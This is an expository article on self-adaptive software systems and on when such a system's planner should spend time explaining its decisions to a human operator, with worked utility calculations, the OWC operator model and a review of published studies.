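# When a Self-Adaptive System Should Explain Itself to Its Operator: Explanation as a Costly Action

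## What changes when explaining is one of the actions a system can choose?

A self-adaptive system is software that monitors its own operation and changes its configuration or behaviour while it runs, so that it keeps meeting its goals. In *Defining Self-adaptive Systems*, Petrovska, Erjiage and Kugele (2025) reviewed the literature and found that researchers share an intuitive understanding of the term but no common definition. The idea owes much to a 2003 paper setting out IBM's vision of autonomic computing. *Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a literature review, places that paper at the start of some twenty years of research.

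The running example is a web shop hosted on a pool of servers. When traffic rises, the shop's software can rent another server from a cloud provider on its own. It can also ask the operator, the person who supervises the system or carries out some of its changes, to connect an unplugged reserve machine in the company's own machine room. This kind of automation is now common; *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) uses Kubernetes, a popular program for running software across many servers, as its industrial example. It is less common to consider whether the software should take two minutes to explain why the reserve machine is needed before asking the operator to connect it.

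### The loop and its vocabulary

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) describes IBM's design for self-adaptive systems, a loop of four steps. The system monitors data about itself and its surroundings, analyses whether it needs to adapt, plans an adaptation, and executes it. The loop is usually abbreviated MAPE-K, after the four steps and the store of knowledge they share.

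In the web shop, monitoring means counting requests and timing pages. Analysis compares the response time with a limit, such as half a second. Planning picks a remedy, and execution sends a command to the cloud provider or a message to the operator. The knowledge store holds the information these steps rely on, such as how many servers are running, what another would cost, and how long one takes to start. If people carry out some of the remedies, the store also has to hold assumptions about people.

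The planner's basic unit is the tactic, a single adaptation action with a condition for its use, an effect, a cost and a latency (the time between starting the tactic and seeing its effect). For example, the system can rent a server only if the company has quota left with the provider. Renting one shortens response times, costs rent, and takes a couple of minutes to work. A strategy combines tactics with tests between them. For example, a strategy might rent a server, wait two minutes, and ask for the reserve machine if pages are still slow.

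The planner compares strategies by a single number, utility, which is a weighted score of the qualities the owners care about, for instance 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × economy, with each quality scored from 0 to 100. The score accumulates while the system runs, so the shop gains little utility for each minute that customers wait. An explanation that delays a remedy prolongs that wait, and the planner can weigh the lost utility against the effect of renting a server on the same scale.

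### Two positions for the operator

An operator in the loop performs or decides a step of the adaptation, like the person who connects the reserve machine. An operator on the loop supervises and may intervene. For example, the shop rents servers by itself, but the operator can cancel a rental that looks like a mistake. One person may do both, but an explanation helps in different ways in each role. Before a task, it can make the operator more likely to carry the task out correctly and on time. During supervision, it can help the operator tell good decisions from bad ones, so that they should cancel fewer good rentals and more bad ones.

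Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, gave the operator in the loop a formal treatment. People can act as sensors, as decision-makers or as effectors, meaning that they carry out the change themselves, and the framework concentrates on effectors. Training and fatigue alter how likely people are to succeed, how long they take, and whether they are willing to start at all. A related book chapter, Cámara, Garlan and colleagues' *Evaluating Trade-Offs of Human Involvement in Self-Adaptive Systems*, draws the consequence that involving operators "should itself be adaptive", so that the system chooses between manual and automated repair with the operator's training, attention and ability in view. From there it is a short step to explanation. If asking a person is a tactic whose success depends on the person's state, then an action that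 changes this state can be a tactic as well. (How a planner represents the state, for instance by the opportunity, willingness and capability to act, is a separate matter.)

### Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

The planner can predict neither the operator nor the traffic with certainty. A standard model for this predicament is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The system is always in some state, it takes an action, and it moves to a next state with a known probability, collecting rewards as it goes. The value of a state is its own reward plus the best average that any available action offers:

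V(s) = r(s) + max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the sum is over all possible next states. For a problem that ends after a few steps, the calculation starts at the last step and works backward.

The web shop's choice can be modeled as a very small MDP. In the invented numbers below, the reserve machine is better than a rented server, but the operator may fail to connect it in time. Explaining takes two minutes, and each minute of slow pages reduces utility by 5 points.

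```
Traffic rises
|
+-- rent a server automatically ............  60
|
+-- ask the operator
|     +-- 0.7  reserve machine connected ... 100
|     +-- 0.3  not connected in time .......  20
|
+-- explain, then ask the operator
      +-- 0.8  reserve machine connected ...  90
      +-- 0.2  not connected in time .......  10
```

Asking outright is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, and explaining first is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74. The planner should therefore leave out the explanation, even though it makes success more likely.

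An MDP has one decision-maker, and everything else in it is chance with known odds. That can be a poor description of traffic, particularly if some of the traffic comes from an attacker. A stochastic multiplayer game gives part of the choices to other players. In the turn-based version that Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche (2017), in *PRISM-games*, define, exactly one player controls each state and selects the action there, after which chance settles the next state. An MDP is the special case with a single player. The planner can then look for a way of acting that guarantees some result whatever the other players do. (Kwiatkowska and colleagues call such a way of acting a strategy too, but they mean a rule that selects an action from the history of the run so far. Work on MDPs usually calls the rule a policy.)

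The estimated loss from explaining depends on the choice of model. In an MDP, the planner weighs a two-minute explanation by the average loss over two minutes. If traffic is modeled as an opponent, the planner must account for a surge during exactly those two minutes, so the estimated loss from the same explanation can be much higher.

Probabilistic model checking can compute probabilities and expected rewards for either model, along with the best policy. It calculates them directly by working through the whole model, whereas a simulation would play the web shop's situation thousands of times and take an average. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish verification, which establishes that a property holds regardless of what a player does, from synthesis, which constructs the choices that make the property hold. A planner needs synthesis, which takes polynomial time for an MDP, while the known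 complexity bound for games is weaker. The method also can't correct bad inputs. If the operator's true chance of success is 0.4 and the model contains 0.7, the tool will compute the wrong choice.

### An output after planning, or a move within it

The familiar design explains a decision the system has already made. Blumreiter and colleagues adapt IBM's loop into one that monitors, analyses, builds an explanation and explains. The build phase, which replaces the planning of new behaviour, searches a causal model of the system for events that could have led to what the system did. The final phase adapts the result to the recipient, giving an engineer more technical detail than an end user.

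This extra loop can be added to any computing system, adaptive or not, and has the advantage of leaving the planner unchanged. It explains only when someone asks (the paper's example is a passenger who wonders why the car is leaving the highway) or when the system departs from its earlier behaviour. These conditions test whether somebody might need an explanation, but none of the four phases compares what the explanation would improve with what it would delay.

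*XRL-DINE*, the technique in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (2023), follows the same design. It shows engineers visually why a system that learns by trial and error made certain decisions at important moments. A study with 54 software engineers examined how well they performed tasks with it and how useful they found it. Explaining after the fact seems reasonable for debugging, because the system doesn't have to delay an action while the engineer reads.

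Two papers from 2020, both co-written by Garlan, make explanation part of the planning step. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) covers an operator who supervises the system, and uses the model checker PRISM. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) covers an operator who makes physical changes that software cannot make. It uses PRISM-games and illustrates the method on a news website under possible attack. The conference programme listed the first paper under new ideas and emerging results, and *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) later developed its framework for an industrial plant.

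In both settings, the planner can choose or omit an explanation tactic, which is the action of giving the explanation. Li and colleagues describe an explanation to a supervising operator by its content, effect and cost. Content is what the operator is told. In the web shop, the explanation might say that the cloud quota is nearly exhausted and only the reserve machine will keep pages fast through the evening. Effect is the resulting change in what the operator does, such as the rise from 0.7 to 0.8 in the tree. Cost is the time and attention the explanation takes and the opportunity lost by giving it.

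The system can also choose what an explanation contains. Suppose a one-line message takes half a minute instead of two minutes, but raises the chance of success only to 0.75. Its expected utility is 0.75 × 97.5 + 0.25 × 17.5 = 77.5, slightly better than silence and clearly better than the full explanation. A planner that could choose only between the full explanation and none would miss this option.

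The 2020 paper on supervision names two costs of explaining: delayed actions and the possibility that a person makes a bad judgement. Delay fits the definition of cost, but a bad judgement is more naturally a negative effect. If an explanation leads a supervisor to cancel a rental that the shop needed, it has changed behaviour for the worse. A model that lowers the probability of a good outcome and also subtracts a penalty for misjudgement counts the same harm twice.

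Staying silent can therefore be the better choice for several reasons. The operator may already be likely to do the right thing, which leaves little for an explanation to improve. The remedy may be urgent. A supervisor who almost never intervenes will behave the same with or without the explanation, so the delay achieves nothing. The explanation may also mislead. A design that explains after planning can suppress messages by a rule, such as no more than one an hour, but it has no common scale for comparing the value of a particular message with the time it takes.

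The option to explain can change which adaptation is best, not only whether the system sends a message. Suppose the operator in the tree is newly hired and connects the machine in time with probability 0.4 if the request comes without an explanation and 0.8 if it comes with one. Asking without explaining is then worth 52, renting a server 60, and explaining before asking 74. A planner without an explanation tactic compares 52 with 60 and rents the server. An explanation module added afterwards can explain well why renting was the better of those two options, but the shop still ends up 14 points worse off than if the system had explained and then asked.

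The conclusion that silence is best holds only for the period over which the planner adds up utility. Adepu and colleagues expect an explanation to improve the operator's knowledge of the system, and so the operator's ability to override it when necessary. That knowledge can outlast the incident, but the tree ends when tonight's traffic does, so the planner doesn't count the benefit of an explanation that would make the operator quicker next month. The choice of planning horizon therefore partly determines when the system explains itself.

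### How much of this the field has taken up

Very little changes, judging by the broadest recent survey, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, June 2026). The review began with 507 publications and kept 105. Only 56 of these define explainability, even counting implicit definitions. The review defines self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime, and 24 of the studies meet this definition, some of them only on a generous reading.

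Beyer and colleagues also propose a scale from level 0, no explainability, to level 5, where a system can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant audience. At level 2, a system recognises by itself which behaviour requires explanation and explains it. Only five realised systems reach that level, according to the review's table, and the higher levels contain only concepts. The review's text places only the loop of Blumreiter and colleagues at level 4, while its table places that loop at level 3 and a different proposal at level 4, but both are mostly conceptual. The scale measures how much a system can explain, so a planner that could explain would not rate higher for correctly judging that it should not.

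A system that explains continuously always has an explanation ready, but it can bury the important ones, so Beyer and colleagues want some filtering. The approaches in their review mostly do this by waiting until a user asks or a criterion is met, such as the detection of an anomaly. Beyer and colleagues call for research into automatic timing, to avoid overwhelming recipients. Triggers are listed as future work for three of the 24 self-explainable approaches.

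The burden on the recipient thus appears as a reason to explain less often, not as a quantity that a planner could weigh against the benefit of a particular explanation. The review's sample includes an article by Sreedharan and colleagues on planners that balance explaining against acting as people expect, but it is not among the 24. Neither of the 2020 papers is in the reference list, probably because the search required a term such as "self-explanation" or "self-diagnosis", while their abstracts refer to explanation in self-adaptive systems. Their absence suggests that two lines of research on nearly the same problem have little connection, but it isn't evidence that anyone examined the approach and rejected it.

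Evaluation with people is the weaker point, and it matters more for a planner than for an explanation module. Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations. Many authors prefer scores they can compute during development, because user studies take time, money and organisation. In these studies, participants typically complete a task twice, with and without explanations, and the researchers ask whether the explanations helped or record performance, such as time or number of clicks. Straub, Sihler and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems*, looked for approaches with an empirical evaluation. They found few, and in those few a mismatch between the stated aims, especially trust and understanding, and what the researchers evaluated.

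The comparison with and without explanations provides nearly what a planner needs, because the difference in success is the effect and the extra time is part of the cost. But to choose between 76 and 74, the planner needs those figures for the operator on duty and the current task. An average readability score or a general finding that users liked the explanations can't replace them.

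## How does the planner represent the operator?

The web shop's planner gave no explanation because it calculated a 70% chance that the operator would connect the reserve machine without one. An operator model is the part of the planner that computes the probability that a task will succeed from a few facts about the person on duty, such as training and stress. The model that Cámara and colleagues used in 2015 came from research on computer security. It describes a person who performs tasks and does not yet include explanations.

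### A model borrowed from computer security

Eskins and Sanders (2011), in *The multiple-asymmetric-utility system model*, wanted to quantify how people's decisions affect the security of a computer system. Traditional security models either left people out or gave them fixed behaviours that did not depend on the system around them. Eskins and Sanders instead proposed the opportunity-willingness-capability (OWC) model, which classifies the elements of a system by whether they affect a person's opportunity, willingness or capability to perform a task. They also represented human decisions explicitly in the model, as human decision points, so that an analyst can calculate how a decision affects the system's security.

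Noureddine, Keefe, Sanders and a fourth author later explained the terms more plainly in a presentation, *Quantitative Security Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (2015). Opportunity means the prerequisites of the task, such as network access or a physical workstation. Willingness is the decision to perform the task, which they assume when the participant is a machine. Capability is the ability to perform it, including knowledge, skills and time. A participant needs all three to complete the task properly. In one of their examples, an engineer whose anti-virus signatures are out of date may have the connection and the skill to update them and still decide not to.

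In this version, willingness is a probability derived from the person's own interests. Noureddine and colleagues assume that people are boundedly rational, meaning that they try to do what is best for themselves but have limited ability to calculate it. Workload, cognitive load, possible sanctions, and frustration or satisfaction with the security policy affect the engineer's choice. *Modeling human decision points in complex systems* (Eskins, 2013) had already developed the approach into a formal modeling language with several methods for calculating the probabilities at a decision point.

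The Illinois group knew that it lacked the numbers to put into such a model. Noureddine and colleagues list as open problems how to quantify the variables, how to determine the utility functions and how to validate the result. Their defence is that the exact numbers are not the goal, since the model only has to help someone judge which of two policies or technologies is riskier. (By January 2016 the group was calling stochastic modeling "a good approximation of human behavior", in CPS-VO's *Data-Driven Model-Based Decision-Making* (2016), while conceding that such behaviour is hard to model.)

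That defence is reasonable for comparing two password policies, because both estimates rely on the same flawed model of the employee and the errors may partly cancel out. It is much weaker for a self-adaptive system choosing between a person and a script, because an error in the operator model affects only one of the two options.

### From stress and training to a probability

Cámara and colleagues adopted the OWC model because existing planners could rank automated strategies by utility but couldn't account for the uncertainty that people introduce. Their test case is DCAS, which collects sensor readings from renewable energy plants such as wind farms. When new devices join the network and the existing processing machines are full, DCAS needs another machine, and there are two ways to add it.

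The automated tactic quickly switches on a preinstalled machine, but it can attach only the new devices to it. An operator working by hand can also move existing devices between machines, which uses the hardware better but takes much longer. In the paper's figures, automation adds 80 data requests per second and the operator adds 150, while each option raises the running cost by one dollar an hour. The operator's only advantage is therefore better performance, and the planner must weigh this against the longer wait and the risk of failure.

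The formulas for that risk are short. Stress runs from 0 to 10 and training from 0 to 1:

```
opportunity  =  on location AND not busy

willingness  =  (maximum stress − stress) / maximum stress

capability   =  1               if training is above 0.8
                training        if training is from 0.4 to 0.8
                training / 3    if training is below 0.4

P(success)   =  willingness × capability
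```

Opportunity is a condition for using the tactic, not a factor in the product, so the planner can't make the request if the operator is away or busy.

For example, an operator who is on site and free, with training of 0.75 and stress of 2, has a willingness of (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8 and a capability of 0.75, so the probability of success is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If stress rises to 6, willingness falls to 0.4 and the probability to 0.3. If stress stays at 2 but training rises to 0.85, capability jumps to 1 and the probability becomes 0.8. Such jumps can make the planner's decisions sensitive to small changes in training.

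Willingness has a much narrower meaning in self-adaptation than in the security research it came from. In the Illinois model, the engineer weighs her own interests and can calmly refuse a task because she sees no point in it. In the formula above, a calm operator is always fully willing, and an operator at maximum stress never succeeds. Cámara and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. Their model puts the system and the operator in a coalition with one shared goal, but they cite Eskins and Sanders to note that people may have their own motives. They planned to represent operators as separate players in later work.

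Capability depends only on training, so stress can reduce an operator's willingness but not their capability. The 2015 paper treats training as a fixed attribute of the person. In the later book chapter, Cámara and colleagues say that training, attention and ability differ between people and may also change within the same person, so a fixed value is plausible for one shift but not for a year.

Cámara and colleagues chose a straight line for stress and two thresholds for training, without basing these functions on measurements. They called the result a candidate model and left live experiments with people to future work. The planner also treats the operator's stress and training as known, although a real system would usually have to infer stress from indirect signs. The formulas are best read as a worked example of how a planner could use an operator model, since no one has yet compared them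 with an operator's behaviour.

### The adaptation as a game

The planner's decision depends on the probability of success, what happens while the operator works, and what happens if the operator fails. Cámara and colleagues describe this as a stochastic multiplayer game between the environment and the system, which includes both the software and the operator.

The players alternate. On its turn, the environment moves the clock forward by one step. On its own turn, the system can start a tactic, continue one that is under way, or do nothing. A request to the operator then unfolds like this:

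1. The system sends the request if the operator is on location and free, a further machine is available and no earlier request is pending. The model marks the operator as busy and starts a latency counter.
2. The counter goes up by one on each of the system's turns until it reaches the latency of the manual task.
3. Chance then settles the outcome. With the probability from the formulas, the new machine starts working and performance rises. Otherwise the model records a failure. Either way, the operator is free again.
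4. After a failure, the system falls back on the automated tactic, which always succeeds in the model.

The adaptation strategy behind the game allows 50 seconds for the operator to produce the intended effect and 10 seconds for the automated tactic. If a request to the operator fails, the system therefore waits a long time before it gets the machine that automation could have started at once.

The latency counter has the same length for every operator. Cámara and colleagues list training and fatigue among the factors that can affect how long a person takes, but in the game those factors affect only the chance of success. The model also doesn't distinguish refusal from failure. An operator who never intends to do the job delays the system as long as one who tries and fails, because the system receives the outcome only when the counter runs out. In practice, an operator who refused immediately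 would be more useful than one who stayed silent, but the model can't represent that benefit.

The environment is nominally an opponent that tries to minimise the system's utility, but in this example it only keeps time. It has no choices to make, so the game gives the same answers as a Markov decision process would. The published results therefore do not test the method's guarantee against a hostile environment. Cámara and colleagues note that a modeller could add other environment behaviour, such as network delays.

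Utility accumulates at every step. Performance counts for 0.8 and economy for 0.2:

```
utility per step = 0.8 × (requests per second / highest possible)
                 + 0.2 × (1 − active machines / available machines)
```

For example, a system that handles 600 of a possible 1,000 requests per second with 3 of its 5 machines scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If it stayed at that level for 200 steps, the length of the paper's runs, it would accumulate 112 points. These figures are invented, but the total is close to the totals the paper reports. The book chapter adds experiments in which different business preferences lead to different outcomes.

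Cámara and colleagues then put a single question to PRISM-games, the model checker for such games. In the tool's notation, slightly simplified, it reads:

```
<<sys>> R{rGU} max=? [ F^c  t = MAX_TIME ]
```

Here `sys` is the system player, `rGU` is the utility defined above, and `F^c t = MAX_TIME` means that utility adds up until the clock reaches its final value. The expression gives the highest expected total that the system player can guarantee, whatever the environment does. Cámara and colleagues computed this total for the automated strategy and for the strategy of asking the operator first. They repeated this over a grid of stress and training levels, running the model checker separately for each point. At each point, the planner selects the strategy with the higher total.

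### When asking the operator pays

Automation scores the same everywhere on the grid because the operator's condition doesn't affect it. The operator strategy's score varies a good deal, and reaches more than 140 points for a fully trained operator with no stress.

| How the system chooses | Average utility over the grid |
|---|---|
| Always automate | 112.75 |
| Always ask the operator first | 114.66 |
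| Use the better strategy at each point | 118.17 |

The two fixed policies perform almost equally on average, but results differ widely between operators. The planner selects the operator strategy in 45.12% of the states and automation in the rest. It never selects the operator strategy when the operator's training is below 0.4, even at zero stress, or when stress is above 8. As stress rises towards 8, the operator needs more training for the planner to select that strategy.

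Cámara and colleagues report that choosing a strategy state by state gives an average improvement of 8.93 points, which they give as 7.94% over automation. But in a footnote they define the improvement as the difference between the better and the worse strategy in each state, which isn't the gain over automation. In states where automation is the better strategy, that difference is what the system saves by not asking the operator, and a system that always automates already has that saving.

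Based on the averages in the table, a company that now automates everything would gain 118.17 − 112.75 = 5.42 points, or about 4.8%. A company that now always asks the operator first would gain 118.17 − 114.66 = 3.51 points, or about 3.1%. The two gains add up to the reported 8.93, but no company could get both, because it can't start with both policies.

The same averages give a rough idea of the stakes in a single decision. All of the 5.42 points come from the 45.12% of states in which the operator strategy wins, so asking is worth about 12 points more than automating there. In the other states, asking anyway loses about 6.4 points on average. A mistaken request costs fairly little because the automated tactic eventually repairs the failure. (Cámara and colleagues write that the operator strategy yields no utility under very high stress. That fits their averages only if it means that the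 operator adds nothing, since the strategy still scores about 106 on average in the states where it loses.)

Because failure does so little harm under these assumptions, choosing an operator who will probably fail can be the right decision. A fully trained operator at stress level 8 has a willingness of 0.2 and therefore a success probability of 0.2, and the planner still chooses the operator over automation. An operator with no stress and training just under 0.4 has a success probability of about 0.13, and the planner automates. The threshold is somewhere between those two probabilities, and it would be higher without the automated fallback or with a longer wait before it.

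The 45.12% is a share of the grid, not of the times a plant needs a new machine. The average gives a fully trained, relaxed operator the same weight as an untrained, maximally stressed one. If a plant employed only operators with training above 0.8 and kept their stress at 5 or below, success probabilities would be at least 0.5 and the planner would always ask the operator. The 4.8% gain depends on the same even weighting, so it can't be used as a forecast for a particular plant.

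### Where an explanation could enter

Unless an explanation tactic changes some quantity in the operator model, the planner will account only for the tactic's cost. In DCAS, capability is the most promising quantity to change. The operator receives a text message to deploy a processor node, followed by the node's identifier. But to do the job manually, the operator must first find out which devices need a machine and decide which of them can go to one that is already running, then restart the machines that receive new devices and deploy the additional one. An explanation that listed the unattached devices and the full machines would do some of this work in advance.

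The 2015 formula does not account for that help, because capability depends only on training, which stays constant throughout a run. Noureddine and colleagues count knowledge as part of capability, so a modeler could extend the formula by letting an explanation raise capability for the current task, say from 0.75 to 0.85, without changing the training level. The size of that increase would be a new assumption, and somebody would have to measure it.

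The 2015 formula leaves out some of the ways an explanation can make an operator more willing to act. An operator who learns that sensor readings will be lost tonight without another machine has a better reason to do the job. In the Illinois model, that reason can change what the operator expects to gain from acting. In the 2015 formula, willingness depends only on stress, so the reason would have no effect unless it also calmed the operator. A long message at a bad moment might raise stress instead. None of the commands that Cámara and colleagues print changes the stress level during a run, so a modeler would have to add both effects.

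An explanation can do the least to improve opportunity. It can't move an operator to the plant. It might persuade a busy operator to put another job aside, but the planner can't account for this because a busy operator never receives the request in the model. Reading an explanation could also keep the operator busy for a while, which the existing busy flag could represent without a new formula.

Because the model multiplies willingness by capability, the same explanation raises the probability of success more for some operators than for others. If an explanation raises willingness by 0.1, the probability of success rises by 0.075 for an operator with a capability of 0.75, but by only 0.01 for an operator with training of 0.3, whose capability is 0.1. Likewise, instructions help very little if the operator is unwilling to do the task. A planner that can choose the content of an explanation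 would therefore do best to give reasons to a skilled but reluctant operator and instructions to a willing beginner.

The published results also allow a rough estimate of how much utility the system gains when the operator is more likely to succeed. Utility is 112.75 where the two strategies tie, at a success probability somewhere between 0.13 and 0.2, and just over 140 at a probability of 1. If the operator gets one attempt, utility rises in a straight line between these points, so each additional 0.1 of probability adds a little over 3 points. An explanation that takes the operator from 0.6 to 0.7 would add about that much, minus whatever the system loses while the operator reads. For an operator who starts below the tie point, part of the improvement only makes asking the operator as good as automation, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 would add about 2 points at most.

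## How does the planner work out whether an explanation is worth its cost?

The planner computes the expected utility of two plans that differ only in whether they include an explanation, and it keeps the better one. The model therefore has to include everything the explanation changes, including the time it takes, what the operator does afterwards, and the utility the system loses in the meantime. The calculation is slightly different for a supervisor, who accepts or rejects what the system proposes, than for an operator who carries out the change by hand.

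### Writing the explanation into the model

In their 2015 paper, Cámara and colleagues give a complete tactic for switching on another processing machine. It can run only if an inactive machine is available. The action selects a machine, attaches unassigned devices to it up to a fixed maximum, and starts it. The tactic succeeds if every device then belongs to a machine. If too many devices are waiting, it fails, and the planner can take the failure as a hint to activate more machines.

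An explanation tactic needs a condition, an effect, a cost and a latency too. Suppose that the web shop's software is about to rent a server and the operator supervises, so that the rental goes ahead only if the operator accepts it. The software can submit the rental as it stands or explain it first. The model below is invented and uses a simplified notation:

```
explain   if phase = 0, operator is free, not yet explained
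          then phase := 1, timer := 0

read      if phase = 1 and timer < 20
          then timer := timer + 1              (utility −0.5)

finish    if phase = 1 and timer = 20
          then phase := 0, explained := true

propose   if phase = 0
          then phase := 2, and
               with probability 0.9 the rental is right
               with probability 0.1 the rental is wrong

judge     if phase = 2, the operator accepts with probability

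                         not explained     explained
          right rental        0.80            0.92
          wrong rental        0.70            0.55
```

The condition prevents the system from explaining to a busy operator or explaining the same rental twice. The latency is the 20 seconds the operator spends reading, and each second subtracts half a point. The explanation doesn't change the servers and only sets the marker `explained`, on which the operator's probabilities depend. Accepting a correct rental earns 100 points, accepting a wrong one loses 400, and rejecting a rental earns nothing.

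The planner chooses only in phase 0, where it can explain or propose. After that choice, chance determines whether the rental is right. The order matters because a policy in a Markov decision process can use everything in the current state. If the model settled at the start whether the rental was right, the model checker could return a policy that explains wrong rentals and stays silent about right ones. No real system could follow that policy, since a system with that information wouldn't propose a wrong rental. If each second of reading subtracts one point, the impossible policy appears to gain 0.1 × (0.15 × 400 − 20) = 4 points over silence, while the best policy the system can follow gains nothing.

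The model checker also needs a query. Garlan's slides show two kinds:

```
<<a>>   Rmax=? [ F success ]
<<a,b>> P>0.8  [ F success ]
```

The first query has the same form as the one for DCAS, and the model checker returns the best policy and its expected reward. The action that this policy selects in phase 0 determines whether the planner should explain. The second query checks whether players a and b can together reach success with a probability above 0.8, regardless of the costs along the way.

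The two kinds of query can lead to opposite decisions. In the first web shop example, explaining raised the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8 but lowered the expected utility from 76 to 74, so a system that maximizes expected utility would stay silent. A requirement that the request succeed with a probability of at least 0.75 would force the system to explain. The owners of a safety-critical system may want such a requirement, but the cost of explaining would then no longer affect the decision unless they also set a limit on delay.

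### The rule for a supervising operator

For a single proposal, a short formula replaces the model. Let q be the chance that the adaptation is right. Without an explanation, the operator accepts right adaptations with probability a₀ and rejects wrong ones with probability r₀. After an explanation, these probabilities are a₁ and r₁. V is the value of accepting a right adaptation instead of rejecting it, W is the value of rejecting a wrong one instead of accepting it, and C is the cost of the explanation. If a rejected adaptation counts as zero, the two expected utilities are

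```
silent   =  q × a₀ × V  −  (1 − q) × (1 − r₀) × W

explain  =  q × a₁ × V  −  (1 − q) × (1 − r₁) × W  −  C
```

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the rule:

```
gain  =  q × (a₁ − a₀) × V  +  (1 − q) × (r₁ − r₀) × W  −  C
```

The system should explain if the gain is positive. The first term is the value of good adaptations the operator would otherwise have blocked, and the second is the value of preventing mistakes the operator would otherwise have let through. Only differences in value count, so if the shop falls back on a weaker remedy worth 30 points whenever the operator rejects a correct rental, V is 100 − 30 = 70.

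The invented figures in the model above show how the rule works. Nine rentals in ten are right. The explanation raises the probability that the operator accepts a right rental from 0.80 to 0.92, and the probability that the operator rejects a wrong one from 0.30 to 0.45. Accepting a right rental is worth 100 points, and rejecting a wrong one is worth 400.

| | Silent | Explain |
|---|---|---|
| Right rentals accepted | 0.9 × 0.80 × 100 = 72 | 0.9 × 0.92 × 100 = 82.8 |
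| Wrong rentals accepted | 0.1 × 0.70 × (−400) = −28 | 0.1 × 0.55 × (−400) = −22 |
| Utility before the cost of delay | 44 | 60.8 |
| Utility if 20 seconds cost 0.5 each | 44 | 50.8 |
| Utility if 20 seconds cost 1 each | 44 | 40.8 |

The gain before cost is 10.8 + 6 = 16.8 points. A 20-second delay at 0.5 points a second leaves +6.8, so the system should explain. At 1 point a second it leaves −3.2, and the system should stay silent. The break-even point is 16.8 / 20 = 0.84 points a second. (The price of a second is simply an input here, and setting it is a problem of its own.)

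Right rentals account for nearly two thirds of the gain because they are so much more common, even though a wrong rental does four times as much damage as a right one does good. The two rises need to be measured separately, because the gain can't be worked out from how often operators agree with the system overall. Agreement rises from 0.79 to 0.883 here, but it could rise by the same amount if the explanation made wrong rentals more convincing too, and the second term would then be negative.

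C covers delay and whatever else the explanation uses up, but not bad judgement, which already lowers a₁ or r₁.

The formula assumes that the operator looks at every proposal. An operator on the loop may be doing something else, and the shop might then go ahead with the rental after the wait. If the operator looks at only half the proposals, the explanation has half its effect on average, but the system still waits the full 20 seconds every time. At 0.5 points a second, the gain falls from 6.8 to 8.4 − 10 = −1.6. The operator would have to look at about 60% of the proposals for the explanation to break even.

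### Is the supervision itself worth having?

The rule compares supervision with and without an explanation, but it doesn't compare either with having no supervisor. In this example, if the shop rented servers without asking anyone, it would expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 points, which is more than the 44 points that asking the operator without an explanation is worth.

The uninformed operator blocks a fifth of the right rentals, which loses 18 points, and stops three in ten of the wrong ones, which saves 12. With an explanation, supervision is worth 50.8 points at the lower price of time, less than a point more than full automation. At the higher price, supervision is worse than full automation with or without an explanation. A company may still want a supervisor, for example because a person has to be legally responsible. But an engineer who saw only the 6.8-point gain from the explanation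 might wrongly conclude that supervision was already better than full automation without it.

The rule also leaves out any value that the operator's understanding has in itself. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey, groups the reasons for involving people into learning their preferences, transparency, and collaboration. Transparency builds trust by helping people understand what the system does. Collaboration mostly uses human expertise to correct the system's errors or combines the strengths of both. Under the rule, an explanation has value only through its effect on the operator's decisions, which falls under collaboration. An explanation that left the operator better informed but changed no decision would have a gain of −C. Owners who want transparency for its own sake would have to add it to the utility function as another weighted quality.

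### Where the chance of being right comes from

In the example, the explanation is worth 12 points before cost if the rental is right (0.12 × 100) and 60 if it is wrong (0.15 × 400). If q is the probability that the rental is right, the expected gain before cost is 60 − 48q. At a cost of 20 points, explaining is worthwhile only if q is below about 0.83. At a cost of 10, it is always worthwhile, because the gain is at least 12 points even when the rental is certain to be right.

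The planner can't take q from the model it used to choose the adaptation. It chose the policy with the highest expected utility under that model, so the adaptation is always right according to the model, and q is 1. The second term of the rule then disappears, leaving only the benefit of stopping the operator from interfering. For a planner built this way, explanations would be useful only for persuasion.

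This conflicts with the usual reason for having a supervisor. Li and colleagues begin their 2020 paper on supervision with the idea that an operator can detect problems the system does not detect. If that is true, q is below 1 for reasons the planner's model doesn't contain, and somebody has to estimate q from other evidence.

The shop's engineers can estimate q from past decisions. If they reviewed 200 earlier rentals and judged 20 of them mistaken, q would be 0.9. They could also estimate q separately for different situations. Suppose only seven in ten rentals are right when traffic follows a pattern the system has rarely met. The gain before cost is then 60 − 33.6 = 26.4, so the system should explain even at 1 point a second, whereas it should not explain when traffic is familiar. A planner with a single q for all situations could not make this distinction. However, the estimate will be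 least reliable for rarely seen patterns, where it matters most, because there are few past cases to count.

### The supervising operator in an industrial plant

Li and colleagues designed their 2020 framework for the case the rule describes. For the application to a plant, they cite a technical report the four of them wrote in June 2020 on analysing and synthesising explanations for a secure industrial control system.

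The journal version, by Adepu and colleagues, evaluates the framework on what they call a realistic industrial control system with adaptive behaviours. (SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37*, a summary of the wider research project, describes this operator as "in the loop", but the role it describes is supervisory oversight, which is being on the loop.)

Suppose such an operator oversees a water plant where the control software receives an implausible reading from a tank's level sensor, treats it as an attack, and closes the inlet valve as a precaution. The operator knows that a technician is calibrating that sensor this morning, but the software has no access to that information. If the software reports only that it has taken a protective measure, the operator has nothing to check. An explanation that names the sensor and the reading lets the operator see the mistake at once and reopen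 the valve, so it raises r₁ much more than the first message does.

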